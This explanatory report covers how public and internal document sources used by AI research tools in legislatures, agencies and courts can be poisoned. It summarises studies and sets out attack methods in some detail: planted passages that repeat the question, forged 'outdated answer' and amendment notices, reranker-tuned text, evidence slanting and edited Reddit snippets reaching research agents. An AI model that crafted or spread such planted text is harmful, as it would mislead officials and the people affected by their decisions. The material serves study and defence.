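# Poisoning of public sources used by language models in legislatures, agencies and courts

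## How government bodies use models that retrieve documents, and what poisoning means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by continuing the text it receives, one fragment at a time. Legislative staff, regulators and judges have begun to use AI tools for research and drafting, and many of those tools use RAG. Poisoning means planting or altering documents so that the system retrieves them and gives an answer the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the official's computer, because adding text to a source the system searches can be enough.

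Retrieval lets a model use a regulation that came out last week and lets the reader click through to the source. Without it, the model answers only from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and which nobody can readily inspect. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit retrieval with more accurate, current and traceable answers. They also reviewed 135 studies of the security problem it creates by making the model's output depend on text that other people control.

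### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at an environmental agency is preparing advice on a proposed wind farm and asks an AI assistant what noise limit applies to wind turbines near homes. A regulation sets the limit at 40 decibels, but someone wants the assistant to answer 50.

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so a limit of 50 decibels allows ten times the sound intensity of a limit of 40. Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so a developer who worked to the wrong limit could put a turbine at roughly a third of the lawful distance from the nearest house. The agency, the regulation and both limits are fictional.

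### From document to answer in five steps

If the agency runs its own assistant, staff first load documents into a document store, the fixed collection that the system searches. Here it might hold the noise regulation, the agency's guidance, past decisions, and reports and letters from developers and residents. If the assistant searches the web instead, a search engine company has already collected pages from every site its software could reach.

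Software then splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, and indexes them. For each passage it computes an embedding, a long list of numbers built so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Many systems also index the words themselves. Splitting loses information, because a paragraph from page 30 of a developer's submission may be indexed without the cover page that names the developer.

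When the analyst's question arrives, the system computes an embedding for that too. A component called the retriever scores the passages against the question and passes on the best few. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, a proposal for verifying the origin of documents in government systems, writes the standard rule in one line:

score(q, d) = sim(η(q), η(d))

Here q is the question, d a document or passage, η the function that computes embeddings, and sim a measure of closeness, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The formula does not account for whether d is true, who wrote it, or whether it is still in force. A regulation about "sound pressure levels at noise-sensitive receptors" can easily score below a blog post that repeats the analyst's words.

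In the generation step, the system combines the selected passages and the question into one block of text, usually with a standing instruction to answer from the passages. The model writes its answer from the whole block. Developers mark off the parts with headings or tags and train models to treat each part accordingly, but a regulation, a blog post and the instruction all reach the model in the same block of text.

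Last, the system attaches citations. At best, a citation shows the analyst which passage the model drew on. If that passage comes from a planted page, the answer is wrong even though the citation is accurate and the link works.

### Three kinds of source

How hard it is to plant a document depends mostly on where the system looks.

Anyone can publish on the open web, and the main filter is the search engine's ranking. Some of the highest-ranking pages consist of user-generated content, which members of the public can add or edit, such as Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles. An attacker can therefore add text to an established site instead of building a new site that ranks well. Chatbots with web search use this material, as do research agents, which turn one question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations.

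A legal database is harder to poison. Commercial ones such as Westlaw and Lexis, and public ones such as a court's own collection of judgments, take most of their contents from courts and legislatures. An outsider cannot upload a ruling directly, so he would have to get false text into something the publisher accepts, for example by misleading the court that writes the judgment.

An agency's own document store can contain text written by outsiders, even though only staff can load it. Patil ranks the material in a government collection by how far a system should trust it, with the Federal Register and the US Code at the top, agency publications and audit reports lower down, and public comments and unsigned old files at the bottom. In the wind turbine case, no member of the public can edit the noise regulation, but anyone can send the agency a letter about noise. If staff index both in one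 store and the retriever uses the plain rule above, it chooses between the letter and the regulation by similarity alone.

### Uses in legislatures, agencies and courts

In March 2026 the US Senate's Sergeant at Arms, whose office runs the chamber's computing, approved Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for work with Senate data. The approval memo, reproduced in full in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, lists research, briefing material and talking points among Copilot's uses. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, these are the first tools cleared for official Senate data, under a policy the Senate has not made public.

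According to the memo, Copilot does not search the Senate's drives, shared folders or email on its own, so a document planted in a shared folder would reach the model only if a staff member put it into the prompt. The memo does not cover web search, which the ordinary versions of all three products offer. When the memo came out, it was unclear how much Senate staff used the tools.

Other parliaments have started from their own records. *ParlementAIre* (2025) describes an assistant, developed with the Swiss Parliamentary Library, that finds parliamentary documents for members. In 2024, Italy's Camera dei deputati issued a call for proposals, *Manifestazione d’interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l’utilizzo dell’intelligenza artificiale generativa*, for prototypes that would help deputies prepare bills by drawing on several types of source. Taglialatela reports in *Le assemblee rappresentative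 nell’era dell’intelligenza artificiale* that the Chamber is now testing several such tools, including Norma, for complex documents, and aids for drafting texts and amendments. All of them run on certified data under human oversight. Certifying the data also restricts who can supply text to the model.

The most careful count for US federal agencies comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) covers 11 agencies, which reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Of the 282, 159 were still only a stated need or were being bought or developed, and GAO found duplicate entries and empty fields in the agencies' inventories. GAO did not count how many of the uses retrieve documents. Some clearly read outside text. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services developed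 one that extracts information from publications to find poliovirus in places thought to be free of it. The Department of Energy's AskOEDI takes questions about the datasets in a public energy collection, including the equipment and assumptions behind them. It appears to be an assistant that draws on the agency's own store of documents, though GAO does not describe how it works.

Agencies have used AI for years to sort public comments, according to an expert in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The clearest case of using it to draft regulations is the Department of Transportation, which plans to use Gemini. This account comes from *Don't Believe the Hype*, which Skerry wrote for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI at every stage of rulemaking. She quotes the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, who called it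 "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". One of her objections is that a model could pull in "information created for the purpose of skewing a rulemaking" from outside the official record. That is a worry about poisoning, but she does not distinguish between material a model learned in training and material it looks up, which require different remedies.

The best data on AI use come from courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 active federal judges, excluding the Supreme Court and some specialised courts, and 112 answered. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, with 30% of respondents using AI for it themselves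 and 39.8% reporting that others in their chambers did. Only 1.8% used AI to make decisions.

| Tool | Type | Judges who had used it for work | Weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research | Legal research | 38.4% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT | General chatbot | 28.6% | 4.5% |
| CoCounsel | Legal research | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Copilot | General chatbot | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | General chatbot | 15.2% | 2.7% |
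| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | Legal research | 8.1% | 1.8% |

These figures are approximate. Even if the judges who answered were typical of the rest, the main figures could be off by about nine percentage points either way by chance, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. Only six appeals judges responded. The respondents also seem unsure what counts as using AI, since fifteen of them named a tool they used and then ticked a box for not using AI in their work.

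The split between legal tools and general chatbots matters more for poisoning than the totals do. The legal tools give judges access to a publisher's collection of law. A general chatbot may search the open web or answer from training alone, and the survey had no question about which. Judges can also receive an AI answer without choosing to use an AI tool. One respondent described doing an ordinary Google search and looking at Gemini's answer "when it pops up".

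State courts may rely more on the open web. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey with the National Center for State Courts, found that about half of judges and law clerks use AI for legal research and another 24% for non-legal research. Court professionals as a whole mostly used public platforms such as ChatGPT. This survey is weaker evidence than the federal one because it had 116 respondents, many of them administrators and technical staff, and because the institute belongs to the company that sells Westlaw and CoCounsel.

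Surveys give less information about how much users check the answers, but a few individual accounts give some idea. One state judge told the institute that he or she had lost a clerk to funding problems and now uses AI tools to compare material with case law and statutes. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool to research a question that came up during a hearing, when a judge has minutes at most to check the answer.

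### What counts as poisoning

A poisoned document is one that an attacker has written or altered so that a model that retrieves it gives the answer the attacker wants. To work, it must rank high enough to reach the model (the retrieval condition) and then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). A page that states the 50-decibel limit in every line fails the first condition if it ranks two-hundredth, and a page that ranks first fails the second if the model answers from the regulation instead.

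Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks that target known questions, such as the analyst's exact query about homes, from those that target any future question on a topic, such as everything officials might ask about turbine noise. They also found that 42 of the 64 studies that mainly present attacks tamper with documents before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 that mainly present defences act at that point.

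The definition of poisoning includes intent, so some cases are hard to classify. If the agency's store holds an old guidance note from when the limit was 50 decibels, the assistant may give the same wrong answer, but that is not poisoning. It is also not poisoning when a trade association publishes a paper arguing that 50 decibels would be harmless. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat it, is harder to classify. Many companies use it to sell things. It becomes poisoning when the aim is to have an assistant report a falsehood or mislead the person who asks, and readers cannot always tell the aim from the text of a page.

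Three other failures can produce the same "50 decibels" on the analyst's screen, and each calls for a different repair.

Training-data poisoning puts false text into the data a developer uses to train a model, and so changes the model itself. The same web page can poison both training data and retrieval. Removing the page from the document store and the index ends its effect on retrieval, but a model that learned the falsehood in training may keep it until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

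Prompt injection is text inside a document that the model treats as an instruction instead of as material to analyse. A poisoned document may contain such text, for example a hidden line telling the assistant to give 50 as the limit. But it may also just state in official prose that the limit is 50, and a filter that looks for instructions will miss that.

Models can also produce plausible but false output without any attacker, which is usually called hallucination. One judge in the federal survey described a law clerk who finished a memo and then asked an AI tool to write its own version. Of the 11 cases the tool cited, 10 did not exist. The judge did not know which tool it was. Jaitley and colleagues point out that legal research products can reduce the risk of fake cases by retrieving real ones, though errors such as a misstated holding are harder to remove.

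The usual advice against hallucination is to look up the source. This catches an invented case, because there is nothing to find, but misses a poisoned document, which exists and contains exactly what the assistant reported. Guarding against poisoning also requires officials to check who issued the document and whether a better source contradicts it.

### What an attacker might want

In the wind turbine case, the attacker's aim is to spread a false fact. This is the simplest aim and probably the easiest to catch, because checking the regulation is enough to expose the error.

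A false legal authority does more damage because it undermines the analyst's check against the regulation. The planted text might be presented as a ministerial circular that raised the limit to 50, or as a tribunal ruling that interpreted the limit as 50. An analyst who opens the regulation and sees 40 then has an apparent explanation for the difference.

An attacker can also slant the selection of evidence without changing any facts. Suppose the analyst then asks whether the 40-decibel limit is stricter than health research supports. If all the passages the model retrieves come from studies that found little annoyance at 50 decibels, the answer will lean toward yes, even though each sentence in it will pass a fact-check. Xu and colleagues list several attacks of this kind, including FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, which steer a system's answers toward one side of an issue.

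An attacker can also make the model omit the regulation. The retriever passes on only the few passages it ranks highest, so the attacker can keep the regulation out by filling those places with harmless but highly relevant text. Other attacks, such as Blocker and MutedRAG, plant text that makes the model decline to answer. In both cases the analyst never sees the 40-decibel rule, and the response contains no false statement or suspicious citation that would prompt the analyst to check it.

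## How planted text takes over answers drawn from a fixed document store

A planted passage can change an answer only if it first outscores genuine passages on similarity to the question. Where the retriever measures similarity by the cosine, the score of a passage d for a question q is:

s(q, d) = η(q) · η(d) / (|η(q)| |η(d)|)

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves the cosine of the angle between them, though some systems skip that step. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The retriever then passes on the k passages with the highest scores. Developers choose k, and most of the experiments below set it at 5.

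*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) derives the two conditions for a successful attack from this rule. T is the set of k passages that the retriever picks from the genuine and planted text combined. A planted passage p must be in T (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads q and T (the generation condition). The attacker usually can't know what else will be in T, so the paper replaces the generation condition with a more workable one, that the model should give the attacker's answer when p is the only passage it reads. This substitute ignores competition from genuine passages, which matters a great deal.

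### The wind turbine question with k = 5

Suppose the environmental agency's store holds a million passages, and the analyst asks what noise limit applies to wind turbines near homes. The table gives invented cosine scores for the five passages that reach the model when the store contains zero, one and five planted passages.

| Place | No planted text | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
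|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency guidance, 0.46 | Planted, 0.74 | Planted, 0.74 |
| 2 | Consultant's report, 0.43 | Agency guidance, 0.46 | Planted, 0.73 |
| 3 | Noise regulation, 0.41 | Consultant's report, 0.43 | Planted, 0.72 |
| 4 | Past decision, 0.38 | Noise regulation, 0.41 | Planted, 0.70 |
| 5 | Resident's letter, 0.35 | Past decision, 0.38 | Planted, 0.69 |

The five planted passages make up 0.0005% of this store, but in the last column they are the only passages the model receives. Adding another million passages about fisheries or road signs would not change the table, because they would all score below 0.35. The planted passages have to outscore only the few genuine passages that are close to the question.

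In the middle column, the regulation is still there, so the model reads both "40" and "50" and has to choose between them. In the last column, the regulation is gone, and only what the model learned about turbine noise in training can counter the planted text.

The gap between 0.74 and 0.46 is invented, but gaps of that size occur in practice. The simplest way to write a passage that scores well is to put the question itself at the start. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, worked out why this is so effective. When they joined a question q to a passage p on some other matter, the embedding of the combined text was roughly η(q) + v, where v is nearly at right angles to η(q). The dot product of the question with the combined text is then

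η(q) · (η(q) + v) ≈ η(q) · η(q)

which is about what the question scores against itself. Even if v is as long as η(q), the cosine falls only to 0.71. Genuine passages start much further away. With Contriever, a widely used general-purpose retriever, the passages that answered medical questions lay at about 70 degrees to the question, a cosine of 0.34. With a retriever trained on biomedical text the angle was 41 to 53 degrees, which leaves the attacker less room.

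### Five texts per question

PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, is the founding study of this attack. It used three public collections that later studies have reused: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts) and HotpotQA (5.2 million), which draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO (8.8 million), which draws on web pages. The researchers picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. Each text had one part meant to get it retrieved and another meant to make the model give the wrong answer. In the version of the attack that requires no knowledge of the retriever, the first part was the question itself, and the second was a paragraph of about 30 words that stated the wrong answer as fact.

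When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Across eight models, the attack succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. Before the attack, the PaLM 2 system had answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

The study's comparisons show that an attack needs both conditions. When the researchers planted only the question, the retriever picked it every time, but the attack success rate was about 3%. When they planted only the false paragraphs on Natural Questions, the retriever picked up about half of them and the success rate was 69%. On HotpotQA, however, false paragraphs planted without the question reached the model almost every time and succeeded on every question. A defender who looks only for passages that repeat a question would miss these paragraphs.

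Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, which was somewhat generous. When they checked the Natural Questions outputs by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

The attacker in this experiment could not see the store or query the model, but knew each question word for word and could add five texts about it. Adding texts is plausible when the store is copied from Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. For an agency's store, whether this is possible depends on what staff index. If the store includes public correspondence, the attacker could send five letters about turbine noise. If it holds only the agency's own guidance, the attacker needs an insider or a way to get false text into that guidance. All eight models tested also date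 from 2023 or earlier.

### From five texts to one

Planting five similar passages about one question is conspicuous, and it works partly because they outnumber the passages that support the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 Natural Questions queries and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single text per question. Because the model still sees genuine passages, the planted text counters them by describing the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information.

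*One Shot Dominance* (2025) gives two main reasons why a lone false document usually fails to change a model's answer. Models favour answers that several retrieved documents repeat and answers that agree with what they learned in training. The paper's attack, AuthChain, tries to overcome both tendencies by covering every element of the question in one self-contained passage, then adding an institution's endorsement and a recent date. Across six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, its success rate averaged 78% on Natural Questions, 82% on MS MARCO and 87% on HotpotQA.

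Two papers from autumn 2026 independently describe a fuller version of the "outdated" story. The planted document presents the old answer as once correct, then describes invented events that changed it. In the wind turbine case, it would give 40 decibels as the original limit and describe a later revision to 50. If a model also retrieves the real regulation, the two documents appear consistent because the planted one gives the real limit as the earlier one.

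In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question, on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). But the document stores were tiny. The one for Natural Questions held only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, on MS MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages. Lu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as results for the full collections.

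Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, did use the full collections. In their method, MONOLOGUE, the attacker first asks the target system six ordinary questions to learn which sources it relies on. The attacker then revises the document against small models on their own computer and adds it to the store only once, so an administrator has no failed attempts to notice.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MONOLOGUE succeeded on 82% of questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA but 40% of those from MS MARCO, where CorruptRAG succeeded on 60%. Across four models and three collections, MONOLOGUE's success rate ranged from 24% to 82%. PoisonedRAG, limited to a single text, succeeded on 10% to 47%.

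Much of the method may be unnecessary. On Natural Questions, a single document that asserted the false answer, with no story about a revision, succeeded 55% of the time. The preliminary questioning raised success from 73% to 82%, which could be chance, and made no difference on MS MARCO. First presenting the true answer as the old one seems to help more. Success fell from 82% to 60% when the document left out the old answer but kept the invented reasons for the change.

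Zhao and colleagues also reran AuthChain and got lower figures than *One Shot Dominance* reports, between 28% and 75%. This is probably partly because *One Shot Dominance* counts any output that contains the false answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues had another model judge whether the output endorsed it. If the false answer is 50 decibels, an assistant that replies "the limit is 40 decibels, although one document gives 50" has been successfully attacked under the first rule but not the second, even though it gave the analyst the correct limit.

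### Rerankers

Many working systems add a second stage between retrieval and generation. The retriever collects, say, 100 passages, and a reranker then reads the question together with each one and picks the best five. This is slower than comparing two ready-made lists of numbers, but it can catch a passage whose opening question doesn't fit the rest of the text.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that an ordinary reranker blocks many existing attacks, even when trained only on clean examples. They attached the user's question to every candidate passage, which cancels the advantage of a passage that already contains it. On Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 73% to 35%. The success rate of CorruptRAG's template version fell from 86% to 3%, and that of a smoother version rewritten by a language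 model fell from 85% to 27%.

The researchers then built an attack against the reranker itself. A language model writes the false passage in the style that rerankers score highly, which is direct, encyclopedic and confined to the question. An optimisation program then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score. With five texts per question, this attack brought the success rate back up to 72%. With one text, the rate was 59% on Natural Questions and 32% on MS MARCO.

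An attacker needs a copy of the reranker to make the character changes, but many rerankers are public, and in some tests text tuned on one worked nearly as well against another. The style alone got 63%. An agency should therefore expect a reranker to stop copied attacks but to do much less against an attacker who has prepared for it.

These figures come from a weak system using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even with the reranker and no attack, it answered only 37% of the Natural Questions items correctly. A system that often fails to find or use the right passage is easier to attack.

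### Medical and legal collections

The studies above use general-knowledge questions, but Xian and colleagues tested specialist medical collections. They ran 225 set-ups, combining three document stores, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted content. The stores were a set of medical textbooks (about 126,000 passages), the clinical reference StatPearls (301,000) and a random sample of 2 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Each planted document was a question followed by the attacker's content.

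The planted document was among the top two results 58% to 100% of the time, depending on the set-up. It ranked about equally well whether the attacker added invented personal data, a false diagnosis or passages about unrelated trivia, as expected from the right-angle argument. The attack generally succeeded more often on sets with long questions, perhaps because the added content then makes up less of the document.

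The legal test was smaller and used questions and answers on Australian law, two retrievers and five kinds of planted content, including two invented legal texts. The planted document was among the retrievers' top two results in 78% to 92% of cases.

The study tested only retrieval, with no language model answering the questions, so it doesn't show how often a doctor or a legal researcher would have received a false answer. Xian and colleagues also argue that an attacker could add text to PubMed because it is publicly accessible. This argument is weak, because public access lets people read PubMed but not write to it. Abstracts get there through journals and publishers, so the attacker would have to publish an article first.

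### A store of building regulations

The test whose document store most resembles an agency's own is in Yingyan He's 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*. Its main store held 850 passages from the UK government's Approved Documents, which give official guidance on meeting building regulations, and the accompanying manual. The test used LightRAG, an open-source program that retrieves passages and also builds a graph of the things they mention and how those things are related. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, wrote the answers from up to 20 passages, without a reranker.

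The thesis is unusually careful for its size. Its author wrote 150 questions, most about a specific value such as the width of an escape stair, and registered the hypotheses before running any attack. Each planted passage followed the PoisonedRAG pattern, repeating the question and then giving a wrong value in a paragraph formatted like a regulation. The experiment attacked 75 questions at a time with five passages each, which put 375 planted passages beside the 850 genuine ones.

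The attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. A question counted as a success if the answer gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one in at least two of three runs. The system cited the planted text in every answer, even with only one planted passage per question, but the success rate was low because the false text didn't displace the true text. With five planted passages, a typical answer cited about twelve sources, seven of them genuine. PoisonedRAG's five texts could fill all five retrieval places, whereas here the model also had real regulations to draw on, and its answers usually followed them.

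The planted text often removed the correct value from an answer without inserting the attacker's. About 60% of answers to targeted questions lacked the correct value, but the attacker's value had replaced it in only about a quarter. Tone would not have helped an official spot the bad answers. In the thesis's comparison of clean and poisoned stores, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, while the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

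Whether the planted value loosened or tightened a safety requirement made no overall difference either. The thesis tested both versions on 127 provisions, and each succeeded 18% of the time, so there was no sign of extra resistance to weaker safety rules.

The thesis's most worrying result comes from its smallest experiment. The author planted forged notices of a 2026 amendment to three provisions, then asked about each provision three times on each of two document stores, the main one and a larger one that contained genuine amendments. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said the forged amendment had replaced the original rule. A typical answer gave the stair width in the 2019 text as 800 millimetres, then said an amendment had changed it to 900.

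Under the thesis's strict scoring, none of the 18 answers counted as a successful attack, because each still contained the old value, and many counted as correct. But a designer who followed these answers would have used the forged value. Three provisions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the pattern fits the autumn 2026 attacks. It suits regulation especially well because rules do change by amendment, and a good assistant is supposed to prefer the newer text.

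### Slanting an answer without a false fact

Most of these experiments plant a single wrong answer, partly because researchers can count how often it appears in the output. Zou and colleagues chose questions with short factual answers for that reason.

An attacker can also slant which evidence the model receives. The analyst's other question was whether the 40-decibel limit is stricter than health research supports. Suppose the store covers twenty relevant studies, of which twelve found annoyance below 50 decibels and eight did not, and the retriever passes only five passages to the model. If the attacker submits accurate summaries of the eight, worded to resemble the question, those summaries may take all five places, and the model would receive nothing about the other twelve.

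The same method can amplify an existing bias in the store. If developers wrote most of the agency's noise reports, four of the top five passages may already favour them, and one planted passage is enough to displace the fifth.

Published attacks of this kind differ in how many questions they cover. FlippedRAG targets particular questions and Topic-FlipRAG targets whole topics. Yang and colleagues list both among attacks on controversial subjects. Phantom, which Zhang and colleagues describe, biases the answer to any question that contains a chosen trigger word. In a planning office, that word could be the name of a company or a village. None of the medical, legal or building-regulation tests measured slant, so for government material there is less evidence about slanted answers than about false values.

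### What weakens the attacks

| Study | Genuine passages in the store | Planted texts per question | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 2.7–8.8 million | 5 | Eight, 2023 or earlier | 88–99% |
| *One Shot Dominance* | Same three collections | 1 | Six, up to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 78–87% (averages) |
| Lu and colleagues | 115–9,139 | 1 | Four, 4–8 billion parameters | 61–91% |
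| Zhao and colleagues | 2.7–8.8 million | 1 | Four, 8–70 billion parameters | 24–82% |
| Yang and colleagues, with a reranker | Same three collections | 5 | Three, 7–9 billion parameters | 50–89% |
| He | 850 | 5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22% |

Each rate is for the study's main attack, and the rates are not directly comparable because the studies score answers differently. The lowest success rate comes from one of the smallest stores, which is a reason to doubt that a large store is protected by its size.

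A larger store helps against planted text only if it adds more good passages on the same question. Xian and colleagues found similar retrieval rates with 126,000 passages and with 2 million. A thesis by He cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. This may be because growth in a small store adds relevant passages that compete with the planted text, while later growth adds mostly irrelevant ones.

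Competition from genuine documents has a clearer effect. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 combinations of settings with two recent open models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b. Adding a second, clean copy of the database pushed planted passages down the ranking by about 1.7 places on average, but nearly all of that benefit disappeared if the attacker had poisoned the second copy too. Planted passages also reached the model about 17 percentage points less often with a retriever that follows links between documents than with one that matches words.

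Passing more passages to the model makes it easier for a planted one to be included but, if the extra passages are relevant and genuine, harder for it to change the answer. Pereira and colleagues found that moving from two passages to five raised the chance of including a planted one by about 9 percentage points. The building-regulation system, which passed on up to 20, included the planted passage every time, but that passage usually failed to change the answer.

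Newer models seem to resist these attacks better, though the evidence is patchy. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MONOLOGUE had an average success rate of 68% against Llama models of both 8 and 70 billion parameters, so size alone did not help. The rate was 52% against Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the newest of the four models. It was lowest against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but that test also included more genuine passages and used stricter scoring. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of 2026, which a legislature or agency is likely to buy. The forged amendments are a reason not to assume that those models would be safe, because a model that reads carefully will detect that one document is presented as replacing another, and may then rely on the forgery.

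The attacker also has to guess the question, but a rough guess is usually good enough. When Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the medical questions, the planted document still ranked in the top two about 80% of the time in most set-ups. With 100 invented questions of the kind doctors might ask, it did so 92% of the time. Rewording reduced the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack only from 72% to 64%.

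A different question on the same subject is harder for an attacker to anticipate than a rewording. Zhang and colleagues note that the template version of CorruptRAG can fail when the user asks a yes-or-no question about the same fact, and they wrote the smoother version partly to fix that. Text planted to answer "What is the noise limit for wind turbines near homes?" would probably work for most rewordings of that question, but it might fail when an analyst pastes in a developer's noise forecast and asks whether the project complies.

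## How edited web pages reach the reports of research agents

In a fixed document store, the attacker's text competes with a limited set of passages, and the attacker can often guess the question. A research agent on the open web is harder to target because the attacker controls neither its searches nor the ranking of the results. If the analyst asks an agent what noise limit applies to wind turbines near homes, the agent writes its own series of searches, with wording that changes from run to run. A search engine then ranks pages from across the web by a method its owner keeps secret.

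New pages, such as one announcing a 50-decibel limit, also start at a disadvantage because no other sites link to them yet. *What Drives AI Citations* (2026), a study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, compared pages within the same website. A page with one standard deviation more links from other sites received 22.7% more citations.

These obstacles are weaker than they seem. An attacker can comment on an old, well-linked page instead of building a new one. He also doesn't have to predict how the agent will word its searches, because many searches on one topic return some of the same pages.

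### The same pages for different questions

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured this overlap at Cornell Tech. They define the recurrence of a page u as the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it:

ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

Here Q is a set of questions on one topic, R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q, and the term inside the sum is 1 if u is among those pages and 0 otherwise. A page that the agent retrieves for 8 of 10 questions has a recurrence of 0.8.

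The study used 176 questions in 11 topic clusters, most of them rewordings of a few starting questions. The topics included cancelling Comcast's internet service, choosing antivirus software or a dating app, buying cryptocurrency, building muscle with supplements, and finding Mexican food near Austin. The researchers picked topics where they expected user-generated content and where manipulation could do harm, so the results don't describe web research in general. They ran the questions through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, using Google results and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

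User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 question clusters, each agent retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions. Two is a low threshold, but OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling Comcast but only one about weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities' sites fill those results.

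The researchers could see only what the commercial agents cited, not everything they retrieved. Of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, 12.1% were to user-generated content, and it cited one video about cancelling Comcast's service in answers to 19 questions. Only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) were to user-generated content. It may have retrieved more than it cited, but the gap suggests that exposure to such content depends heavily on the product. Other evidence is also mixed. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which social platforms were almost absent from AI answers.

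### A simulated attack on one page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov put a program between each agent and the search engine to avoid planting falsehoods on live pages. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-generated page that had come up most often in ordinary runs. When that page appeared in the results, the program added a short text promoting an invented product or service; otherwise it changed nothing.

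Reddit blocks these agents from opening its pages, so they usually see only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows under a link. The main test added about 13 words to the snippet.

The study separates two events. E is exposure, meaning that the altered text reached the agent, and M is mention, meaning that the report named the attacker's invented target. No report named the target without exposure, so

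Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M|E]

where Pr[M|E] is the share of exposed runs that named the target. The first factor corresponds to the retrieval condition and the second to the generation condition.

| Test | Agent | Exposed runs, as a share of all runs | Target named, as a share of exposed runs | Target named, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
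| One page, snippet | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| One page, snippet | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Three pages, full text | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| Three pages, full text | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| Three pages, full text | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| Health supplements, snippet | Co-STORM | 21.5% | 46.5% | 10.0% |

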